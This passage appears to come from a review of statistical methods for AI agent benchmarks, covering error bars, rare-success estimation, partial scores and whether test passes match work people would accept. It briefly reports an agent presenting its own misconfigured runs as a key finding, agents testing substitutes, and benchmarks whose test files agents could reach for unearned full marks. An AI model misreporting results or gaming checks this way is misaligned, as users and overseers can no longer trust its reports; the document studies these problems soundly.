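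Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of a Qwen model before and after further training shows how much pairing results by task can matter. On 98 retail tasks, the success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, with standard errors of 4.1 and 4.2 points. If the two rates are treated as separate results, they are indistinguishable, because the 3.9-point gain would have a standard error of 5.9 points. The paired standard error is 0.8 points, which would make the gain nearly five standard errors. But run-to-run noise alone would produce a standard error of about 0.8 with 20 runs per task, so the paired figure seems to apply only to these 98 tasks. For retail tasks in general, it is safer to count how many tasks improved and how many got worse. The pass rate rose on 45 tasks and fell on 16, and a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

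Pairing requires no extra testing when two agents have already attempted the same tasks, but it does require their results on each task, and leaderboards often publish only averages. It also helps little if the agents are good at different tasks, since ω² is then large.

### Related tasks and tasks of the right difficulty

The formulas so far treat tasks as independent draws, but benchmarks often contain groups of similar tasks. An agent that can't use a certain database will fail every task that needs it. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the covariances between tasks in the same group to the usual variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

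The formula for repeated runs also works for related tasks. Ten tasks from one family with a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 2.7 unrelated ones. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. Nguyen and Fithian went further when they compared statistical models, calculating confidence intervals by treating the 79 families, rather than the 228 tasks, as independent. In SWE-bench Verified, the natural groups are the software projects. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) found that with 75% of the benchmark's tasks, the number of unresolved comparisons was still above the study's target. It fell below the target with 90% of the tasks, when the sample covered more projects.

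Extra tasks can't correct for everything that a benchmark holds fixed. A model may do unusually well in one scaffold, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows that this limits a ranking's reliability, however many tasks it includes. If the variance from these model-scaffold pairings is half the variance between models, a test with one scaffold can't have a reliability above 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Using two scaffolds raises the limit to 0.80. For the same reason, spreading a fixed number of tasks over several benchmarks can be better than taking them all from one.

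Evaluators can also choose tasks near the agents' level. Under the simplest form of item response theory, the information in a run is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a pass. A run at p = 0.5 gives as much information as about 2.8 runs at p = 0.1, or 25 runs at p = 0.01. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) therefore tests a rule that keeps only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. The rule doesn't suit every benchmark, as only four tasks in SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, fell in that range. The success rate on the selected tasks also doesn't measure how much of the whole benchmark an agent can do.

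### Error bars in practice

When Miller's guide appeared in 2024, developers rarely published error bars, and some they did publish were wrong. The report on the Llama 3 models applied the pass/fail formula to fractional scores, which usually makes the intervals too wide. An evaluator who does this with a graded score loses the extra statistical power that graded scoring was supposed to provide. Miller noted that Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's testing software, calculates the error bars correctly.

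US government evaluators now give similar advice. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026 on draft guidance that covers language models and agents. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against generalizing beyond what a benchmark was meant to test. A separate NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to item response theory. These models estimate each task's difficulty and how much variance comes from each source, so they can show whether more tasks or more runs would help.

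Many agent benchmarks are too small for fine comparisons, regardless of the scoring formula. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has 24 tasks with one run of each per condition, so a single task changes the score by 4.2 points. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error would be about 10 points. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) used 30 paired tasks with five runs each, and could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 to 16.0 points.

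The usual error bars also become unreliable on small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against using them with fewer than a few hundred tasks. For example, Kimi K2.7 Code passed none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, so the pass/fail formula gives a standard error of zero. But with one run per task, an agent with a true success rate of 4.4% would still score zero about one time in twenty.

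## Can partial progress stand in for success not yet seen?

When an agent fails every run, evaluators still need to know how high its success rate could be. An agent that passes with probability p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence,

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an agent fails all 10 of its runs at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Li and colleagues put the price of Grok 4.5 at 11 dollars a run, so 3,000 runs of a single task would cost 33,000 dollars.

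Even a 1% chance of success can matter, because someone who makes 299 independent attempts to break into a network at those odds has a 95% chance of getting in at least once. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour developers never saw in testing can become prominent once enough people use a model. The upper bound also holds only under the conditions of the test, and a better scaffold might raise a 1% chance to 10%. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves a system can do at least that much, but doesn't show how much more it could do.

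### Sampling until something passes

The most direct way to measure a small probability of success is to keep sampling until the model succeeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, call this PassUntil. They sample answers until r of them pass, count the total samples, K, and estimate the pass probability as r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stop at about 100,000 samples if nothing has passed.

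Hu and colleagues tried PassUntil on language models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The smallest models scored zero on ordinary tests, but PassUntil measured success probabilities of around 1 in 100,000, which rose steadily with model size. Hu and colleagues used the smaller models' results to predict the largest model's score at writing code to within 0.05%. On some other tasks, success rose faster than their formula allows.

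PassUntil counts any correct solution, so it doesn't rely on the probability of a single reference answer. It doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, where guessing soon produces a pass. With r this small, the estimate for a single task is rough. If the true probability is 1% and r is 1, the average estimate is 4.7%, because a lucky pass on the first or second try gives an estimate of 100% or 50%. With r = 2, the average is 1.9%. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead would remove this bias for r = 2 or more.

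The larger problem for agents is cost. Like ordinary testing, PassUntil needs 1/p samples on average to get one pass. Sampling 100,000 short answers is affordable, but 100,000 agent runs at $11 each would cost $1.1 million.

### Milestones and expert help

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two cheaper methods in 2024, when they tested models for dangerous capabilities. The milestone method splits a task into stages that the agent has to pass in order. Evaluators start the agent at each stage as if it had already passed the earlier ones, measure how often it passes, and multiply the results:

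$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\cdots P(M_n \mid M_{n-1}).$$

If an agent has a 0.4 probability of passing each of five milestones in turn, its probability of completing the whole task is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. An evaluator who made 100 full runs would have a 36% chance of seeing no passes. If they instead made 100 attempts at each milestone, they would see about 40 passes at each. The total work would be similar, because each attempt covers only part of the task.

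Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, proved that the milestone method never has a larger variance than full runs if its assumptions hold. Relative to the square of the true probability p, the variances with N full runs and with N attempts at each milestone are

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\right).$$

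In the example these come to 96.7/N and 7.5/N, so the milestone method reduces the variance by a factor of about 13.

If the agent can't get through the milestones at all, Phuong and colleagues use the "expert best-of-N" method. At each step, the model proposes N possible actions and a program sorts them by the probability the model gave them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would help. If that action is number i on the list, the step is given a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The probability falls down the list because an expert who has to look further is giving the agent more help. The probabilities for all the steps are multiplied to estimate the agent's chance of completing the task.

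### How the two methods did on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. They chose tasks where each stage depends on the one before, which should favour the milestone method. The milestone estimates used 100 attempts at each stage, starting from the agent's own earlier successes. The expert estimates used three runs per task, with 16 proposed actions at each step.

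They compared the estimates with 100 full runs, which they scored in two ways. One required a correct answer at every milestone in order, and the other only a correct final answer. The results in per cent were:

| Task | Model | Full runs, every milestone | Milestone estimate | Full runs, final answer only | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a script twice | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.8 |
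| Debug a program | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 36 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | GPT-3.5 | 20 | 18 | 25 | 0.0 |
| Collatz sequence | GPT-4o | 72 | 67 | 76 | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | GPT-4o | 38 | 32 | 48 | 1.7 |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | GPT-4o | 46 | 39 | 79 | 0.4 |
| Analyse food sales | GPT-4o | 73 | 77 | 95 | 5.5 |
| Fibonacci number | GPT-4o | 27 | 25 | 29 | 1.7 |
| Volume of freon | GPT-4o | 58 | 56 | 91 | 0.2 |
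| Repeated doubling | GPT-3.5 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0.4 |

The milestone estimates are close to the true rates under the first way of scoring, where only one task's true rate fell outside its confidence interval. But users normally care about the final result, and the method underestimated how often agents achieved it. Its estimates averaged 44%, against a true average of 58%, and seven of the ten true rates lay above its intervals. The misses on the marathon and Collatz tasks were under two points and could be chance, but the gaps of 35 and 40 points on the freon and scavenger-hunt tasks are clearly too large for that.

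The method misses runs that reach the right answer without passing every milestone. An agent may do the stages in a different order, skip one, or get a stage wrong and correct the mistake later. Suppose the agent in the five-milestone example later repairs a quarter of the milestones it misses. Its chance of eventually getting each milestone right is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, and its chance of finishing the task is 0.55⁵, or 5%. The milestone method still gives 1%. More attempts would narrow the interval around that 1% but wouldn't move it towards the true value, so the extra precision could be misleading.

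The starting point of each stage can make the estimate too high or too low. Phuong and colleagues started later stages from a human-written solution. If that solution is tidier than what the agent would have produced, the later stages become too easy and the estimate could be too high.

The expert method did much worse. Its estimates averaged 3% and were too low on all ten tasks, even though Højmark and colleagues left out runs that failed despite the expert's help, which should have raised them. The estimates were low because the method assigns a probability of at most 1/2 even to an action that the agent would nearly always choose. GPT-3.5 solved the doubling task 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight steps at 1/2 each would give. Adding ten trivial steps to an easy task would divide its estimate by about a thousand, so no formula could convert these scores into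 success rates for all tasks.

Evaluators need these methods most when success is rare, but success was rare on only one of the ten tasks. On that task, the milestone estimate was 0.1%, while 3 of the 100 full runs got the final answer right. An underestimate this large is worrying in a test of dangerous capabilities, though it comes from a single task with old models.

### Using progress to choose which runs to continue

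Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing methods that scientists use to simulate rare physical events. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since adapted one of them in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The method starts many outputs at once, pauses them at checkpoints and groups them by how promising they look. It then copies outputs in groups with few outputs and drops some from groups with many. Each output has a weight, and the copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged.

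Suppose 100 outputs start with a weight of 0.01 each, and 5 of them, with a combined weight of 0.05, look promising at the first checkpoint. The method replaces those 5 with 50 copies that weigh 0.001 each, and reduces the other 95 to 50 that weigh 0.019 each. If 10 of the promising copies succeed and none of the other outputs do, the estimated probability of success is 10 × 0.001 = 1%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average, whatever measure of progress they use to form the groups. A bad measure makes the estimate noisier but doesn't lower it the way a skipped milestone lowers a product. An output that looked hopeless but succeeded still counts with its full weight.

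Liu and colleagues found their method more efficient than ordinary sampling in experiments on unsafe text, such as toxic stories, but they didn't test agents. To copy an agent halfway through a task, evaluators would also have to copy its files and running programs, which is feasible in a sealed-off environment but not on live websites. Liu and colleagues also judge how promising an output is partly from the model's internal activity, which outsiders can't see in closed models. Milestones could replace that information, which is probably a better use of them than multiplying their pass rates.

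### Predicting many attempts from a few

Evaluators can also use results from other tasks to estimate how an agent would do with many more attempts. The average success rate isn't enough for this, because it doesn't show how success varies across tasks. An agent that passes each task with probability 1% has a pass@100 of 63%. An agent that passes 2% of the tasks half the time and never passes the rest has the same average, but its pass@100 is only 2%.

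Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore estimate how the pass probability varies between tasks. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that best explain the number of passes on each task, and the forecast is then

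$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\ \beta + k)}{B(\alpha,\ \beta)},$$

where B is the beta function. They also spend more of their samples on the hardest tasks, since tasks that a model passes a quarter of the time reveal almost nothing about rare successes.

The most common earlier method fitted a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k. Kazdan and colleagues note that the fitted points aren't independent, because they all come from the same samples, and that the relationship may stop being linear at values of k nobody has observed. Their own forecasts, made from 10,000 samples in total, were much closer than the straight line's to the results of 10,000 samples per problem. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses the same kind of model to predict how often language models succeed in at least one of several attempts within a token limit.

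Kazdan and colleagues assume that each attempt at a task succeeds independently with a fixed probability, so their method doesn't cover an agent that learns from its failed attempts. They also assume that this probability is never zero, so their formula predicts that an agent will pass every task with enough attempts, including any that faulty tests make impossible. If an agent has never passed a task, the forecast for that task depends mainly on the other tasks and on the choice of curve. Such a forecast may be reasonable for one more mathematics problem in a large collection, but it is weak evidence about an unusual job such as attacking a specific network.

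### Do partial scores put agents in the same order?

Evaluators who only want to know which agent is ahead need the partial score to rank agents in the same order as strict success would, not to estimate a probability. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for 12 models on 61 programming tasks. Each task reveals its requirements in two to eight stages, and after each stage the agent can receive up to two reports of what still fails. A strict pass requires the final program to meet every requirement and keep its original functions working. The partial score is the share of requirement groups that the final program meets.

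Both scores put the same seven models in the top seven and the same model last, and the rank correlation between them is about 0.90. The order changes within those groups, as six of the models show:

| Model | Strict passes (of 61) | Requirements met, all runs | Requirements met, failed runs | Failures from a broken build or crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 82% | 36% | 3 of 17 |
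| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 79% | 30% | 6 of 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 85% | 48% | 1 of 18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43 | 87% | 54% | 0 of 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 39 | 70% | 18% | 9 of 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37 | 76% | 40% | 5 of 24 |

GPT-6 Astra falls from first place to third on the partial score, GPT-5.6 Sol falls from a tie for second to sixth, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rises to first. Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro swap eighth and tenth place. The top of the strict ranking is uncertain, because Astra leads by one task and its 95% interval runs from 60% to 82%.

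Much of the difference comes from how the models fail. A program that doesn't build or crashes on starting usually fails every check. Feng and colleagues attributed 69 failures to this, and 65 of them met none of the requirements, though some may have needed only one small correction to work. Of the 70 failures where the program ran but behaved wrongly, 58 earned some credit. Models that keep the program running therefore tend to get higher partial scores. Keeping it running is useful, but it doesn't mean the model is close to success.

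The correlation of 0.90 also overstates how much evaluators can learn from failed runs, because a run that passes gets full marks on both scores. When partial progress is scored only on failed runs, its correlation with strict success drops to between 0.4 and 0.5. This comparison slightly disadvantages strong models, because their failures are mostly on the hardest tasks. But evaluators have only failed runs to work with when no agent has passed a task yet.

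### When progress predicts success

A high partial score is a good sign if the remaining work isn't much harder than the work already done. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a navigation benchmark with 180 tasks, a Gemini model reached the first required stop in 70.0% of runs and Sol in 67.8%. Gemini then failed later in 43.3% of all runs and Sol in 23.9%, so Gemini completed 26.7% of the tasks and Sol 43.9%. Judging the models by early progress would have favored the one that completed fewer tasks.

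In the extreme case, an agent passes each of the first four milestones 80% of the time and fails the fifth in all 100 attempts. It often passes four of the five milestones, but its plausible maximum success rate is 3% on the fifth and only 0.8⁴ × 3%, or about 1.2%, on the whole task. Near misses are common in real tests. In *FACET* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, agents satisfied 89.4% of individual checks but completed only 20.9% of runs, and the failures clustered just below the pass mark. Whether these agents are about to succeed depends on which checks they still fail, and the average doesn't show that.

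The milestones also have to lie on every route to the goal. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a disk-moving puzzle where this was true. All agents followed one strategy, the correct move at each step was known, and the error rate per step stayed stable as the puzzle grew. The researchers could therefore estimate success over a million steps by testing a random sample of steps. *SUPER* (2024), which tests whether agents can run research code, acknowledges that most jobs allow more freedom.

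Even when every stage is necessary, multiplying can still overestimate success if later stages are harder. In *FeatureArc* (2026), another benchmark where software requirements build up, agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs. Five stages at that rate would mean a success rate of nearly 10%, but agents completed only 1.5% of runs on tasks with five or more stages. Part of the gap may be because these tasks also had harder first stages. Before relying on a milestone estimate for a task that no agent has passed, evaluators can use the same method on easier tasks of the same kind and compare the estimates with the actual rates of full success.

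A near miss becomes a success only if the agent can find and repair what is wrong. Feng and colleagues followed 733 stages that failed at first. Agents fixed 15.4% of them within two corrections, nearly always on the first. Of the successful repairs to a single requirement, 20.9% left another one unmet. Agents also broke 11.4% of the requirements that had worked earlier. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had the best partial score, repaired 12% of its failed stages, while Grok 4.6 repaired 25% despite a much lower partial score. In three quarters of the final failures, the agent had either not tested the program as a user would run it or had tested a substitute. An agent that doesn't know which requirement it has missed can stay at a partial score of 90% for a long time. Evaluators can measure the ability to repair failures directly by showing an agent what failed, letting it continue and counting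 how often it finishes the job.

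## Do higher scores mean work people can use?

An agent can pass every check in a benchmark and still produce work that its user has to redo, because automated checks cover only part of what people want. The most direct way to measure how well scores reflect usable work is to score the same work with the benchmark and also have people judge it by the standards of the job. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where many projects already have automated tests and maintainers who decide whether to merge a proposed change, or "patch", into the official code.

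### Code that passes its tests

In 2025 METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent never saw the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions, and it passed them in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that all 15, including the four that had passed every test, needed substantial further work before they could be merged.

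| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The two groups look similar except in the first row. Passing the tests showed that the main function probably worked, but it showed very little about the rest. But four patches is a small sample, and by the formula from the previous section, no successes in four attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 53%.

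Patches that aren't mergeable can also have value. METR's reviewers estimated that the four passing patches needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the tasks. The average over all 15 patches was 42 minutes, so the failing ones needed about 48. These estimates imply that the agent would have saved people time, but METR's trial, which supplied these tasks, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The trial is better evidence because the estimates are rough and the reviewers hadn't written the original code.

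METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study, and this time maintainers reviewed the patches. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest judged 296 patches by five models for 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written a patch, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which had counted against every passing patch in the earlier study.

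The models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems on average, and the maintainers would have merged a patch on about 21%. Some of this gap comes from the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches METR showed them, all of which the projects had already merged. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' merge rates by 0.68, which shrank the gap from 35 percentage points to 24. The remaining gap was still far larger than chance could explain, and roughly half of the passing patches would still not have been merged.

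METR's correction, dividing by 0.68, is right if reviewers wrongly reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. Suppose they also accept 10% of bad ones. They accepted about 37% of the passing patches, so the share s that was good satisfies 0.68s + 0.10(1 − s) = 0.37, which makes s about 47%, compared with 55% under METR's correction. If reviewers make both kinds of mistake, the correction slightly overstates the share of good patches.

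The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. The human patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them were rated at 80% or more, although only 68% were accepted, so many rejections were evidently close calls. Accepting every patch rated above 80% would cut the unadjusted gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate from 35 points to 24, so about a third of the gap depends on where reviewers set the threshold. The lower threshold also helps the human patches, and after adjustment the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

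Some of the improvement in test scores didn't produce more patches that maintainers would merge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the number of mergeable patches hardly rose. Most of the change came from problems where the older model's patch failed the tests and the newer model's failed only on code quality. Maintainers also found GPT-5's code substantially worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, although the two models passed the tests on similar numbers of problems (61 and 63). METR estimated that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence, since the difference shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best of their time.

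METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. But the study does show that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's bug reports unaided.

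### An employer's standard

Tests are a natural way to score code, but nobody has a test for a good chart or a sensible research plan. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* suggested that people pick tasks from their own work and regularly check how well AI does them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, did this in October with six models, using the standards Epoch AI applies to its own staff. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

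Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in a second round in November, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

These three results cover the same two models, but each would be useful to a different person. A manager who wants to hand over a task without checking the result needs the strict score, which is zero for both models and so gives no reason to prefer either. An employee who plans to correct a draft should look at the graded score, which clearly favours Fable 5.2. The index is the best of the three for following AI progress across many fields, but going by the index, Epoch AI would have expected similar drafts from both models.

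An index can hide such a difference because strengths in one field offset weaknesses in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, in the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Astra trailed 164 to 167 on software benchmarks alone. Most benchmark tasks are also easy to grade, and models do worse on the open-ended parts of Epoch AI's work.

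Work with a graded mark of 65% can contain a fatal mistake. In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader could give credit for the code, the layout and the statistics even though the conclusion was wrong. Hong and colleagues warn that models may also earn their marks on the easier requirements, so a mark of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the work is done.

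The zero success rate under the strict standard also depends on which tasks are included and where the pass mark is set. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the October set because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop each task once a model can do it, the success rate on the remaining tasks will stay near zero however much of the job AI takes over. On a data centre analysis, two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor, so a lower pass mark would have produced some passes.

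The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks, because hand-graded sets are small. Suppose the November round had 11 tasks, like October's, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average gap would then be 20/√11, or about 6 points, and the lead would be convincing. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be about 9, and the lead could, just barely, be due to chance.

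### Comparing agents with professionals

Evaluators can compare an agent's work with a professional's instead of writing down a standard. OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in the same occupation see the model's version and a professional's without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 50%, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

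The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Its 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of human work worth more than $140,000, according to Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs*. That averages more than 25 hours and $580 per project. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with those the paid freelancer delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main score, the automation rate, as the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

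The best agent automated 2.5% of projects at launch in October 2025. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the last figure as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) According to a passage quoted in Human Progress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation*, the newer models also had better scaffolds, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the models.

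GPT-5 won or tied about 40% of its comparisons on GDPval but automated only 1.7% of the freelance projects. Both scores come from comparing its work with a professional's, so the tasks probably explain most of the difference. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and come with clear instructions, while the freelance projects take several times as long and often require working with images, sound or 3D models. A company that took GDPval's 40% as the share of jobs it could hand over to GPT-5 would have greatly overestimated how many projects like these it could automate.

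Because so few projects passed at first, the Remote Labor Index also ranks agents against each other. Evaluators compare two agents' deliverables for the same project, and a statistical model turns their choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Human professionals are fixed at 1,000. An agent with rating $R_A$ should be preferred to one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

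At launch, the leading agent, Manus, had a rating of about 510 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 410, so evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. Their automation rates were 2.5% (six projects) and 0.8% (two projects), too few successes to show a difference. The ranking can therefore separate the agents as a graded score would, without anyone having to choose milestones or weights. But you can't tell from the ranking alone that a client would have rejected nearly everything either agent made.

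Other work-based benchmarks rank models differently. Agents' Last Exam converts real projects from 55 occupations into tasks that a program can grade, without human judges, according to its announcement, quoted in the newsletter *AI #172*. It put Fable 5 (about $15.70 per task) and GPT-5.5 (about $3.80) in the same performance group, whereas Fable 5 automated two and a half times as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5. The tasks and scaffolds also differ, so the absence of human judges may not explain the different results.

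The choice of occupations can change which model ranks first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think benchmarks should cover the fields where the best models will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, rather than fields chosen by their share of the economy. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their 206 tasks despite being weak at software engineering, but it was well behind Fable 5.2 in Epoch AI's results. Both results can be right, so a buyer should look for the benchmark that most resembles the work they need done.

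### When the scorer is wrong

The scorers discussed so far measure too little. Scorers can also be wrong, and then neither a strict nor a graded score helps. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is meant to catch such errors. Its two main parts cover whether an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill in question, and whether a passing score means that the agent solved the task. A third part covers what the benchmark's designers should disclose. They applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks and found errors that could distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

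Some of τ-bench's airline customers ask for things that the rules forbid. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could earn full marks without doing any of the freelance jobs, because the setup left the test files within its reach. KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics chips, checked them on too narrow a range of inputs, which raised the measured rate of correct programs by 31 points. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

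These faults affect graded scores at least as much. A program that skips part of a calculation may be very fast, so a score based on speed would rank it above a correct program unless the check for correctness is thorough. An agent that can edit the test files can get partial credit as easily as full credit.

How much a weak test matters depends on how good the agent is. If an agent truly succeeds in a share s of runs, the scorer wrongly fails a share f of the good runs and wrongly passes a share g of the bad ones, the measured success rate is

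$$s(1-f) + (1-s)\,g.$$

Suppose a grader wrongly fails 4% of successful runs and wrongly passes 5% of failed ones. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time then gets a measured rate of 59.6%, and almost all its passes are genuine. But if the agent succeeds only 2% of the time, its measured rate is 6.8%, and more than 70% of its passes are false. Evaluators who see a first few passes on a very hard task should therefore read those runs before they announce a new ability.

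Tests can also be too strict, particularly when they are based on one programmer's solution. In 2025 Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI later audited 138 problems and found enough serious flaws to put the share at 16% or more. METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of the 27 problems they checked. However, OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests, and METR's sample was small. As agents improve, flawed problems will make up a growing share of their remaining failures, so errors that hardly affected a comparison between agents at a success rate of 30% can dominate it at 80%.

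Some checks take little effort. Evaluators can run an agent that does nothing and publish its score next to the others, so readers know that scoring 38% on the airline tasks takes no ability. Subtracting that score from everyone's result would be too crude, because refusing a forbidden refund is real work. Evaluators can also compare failed attempts with the instructions to see whether the tests demand something the agent was never told. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a procedure that starts this way, with an automated filter that reads the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flags likely faults. Agents then help audit the flagged tasks, and experienced engineers also examine them.

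Outsiders often can't make these checks. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight benchmarks and graded one as verified and three as flawed. It couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them was public.

### Can a cheap score replace human judges?

Defenders of automated scoring can reply that human judgement isn't fully reliable either. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. In GDPval, each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average, and each new model needs new comparisons, whereas a test suite can be rerun next year with almost no work and give the same result. Human standards also change over time, and METR expects that maintainers may change what they require of code as agents write more of it.

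High agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they share a standard when nearly all projects fail. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed about 94% of the time on whether a project was acceptable. But two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

GDPval gives a harder test because its comparisons were less one-sided. OpenAI built an automated grader for it from GPT-5. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a set of research notes, reports that this grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71%.

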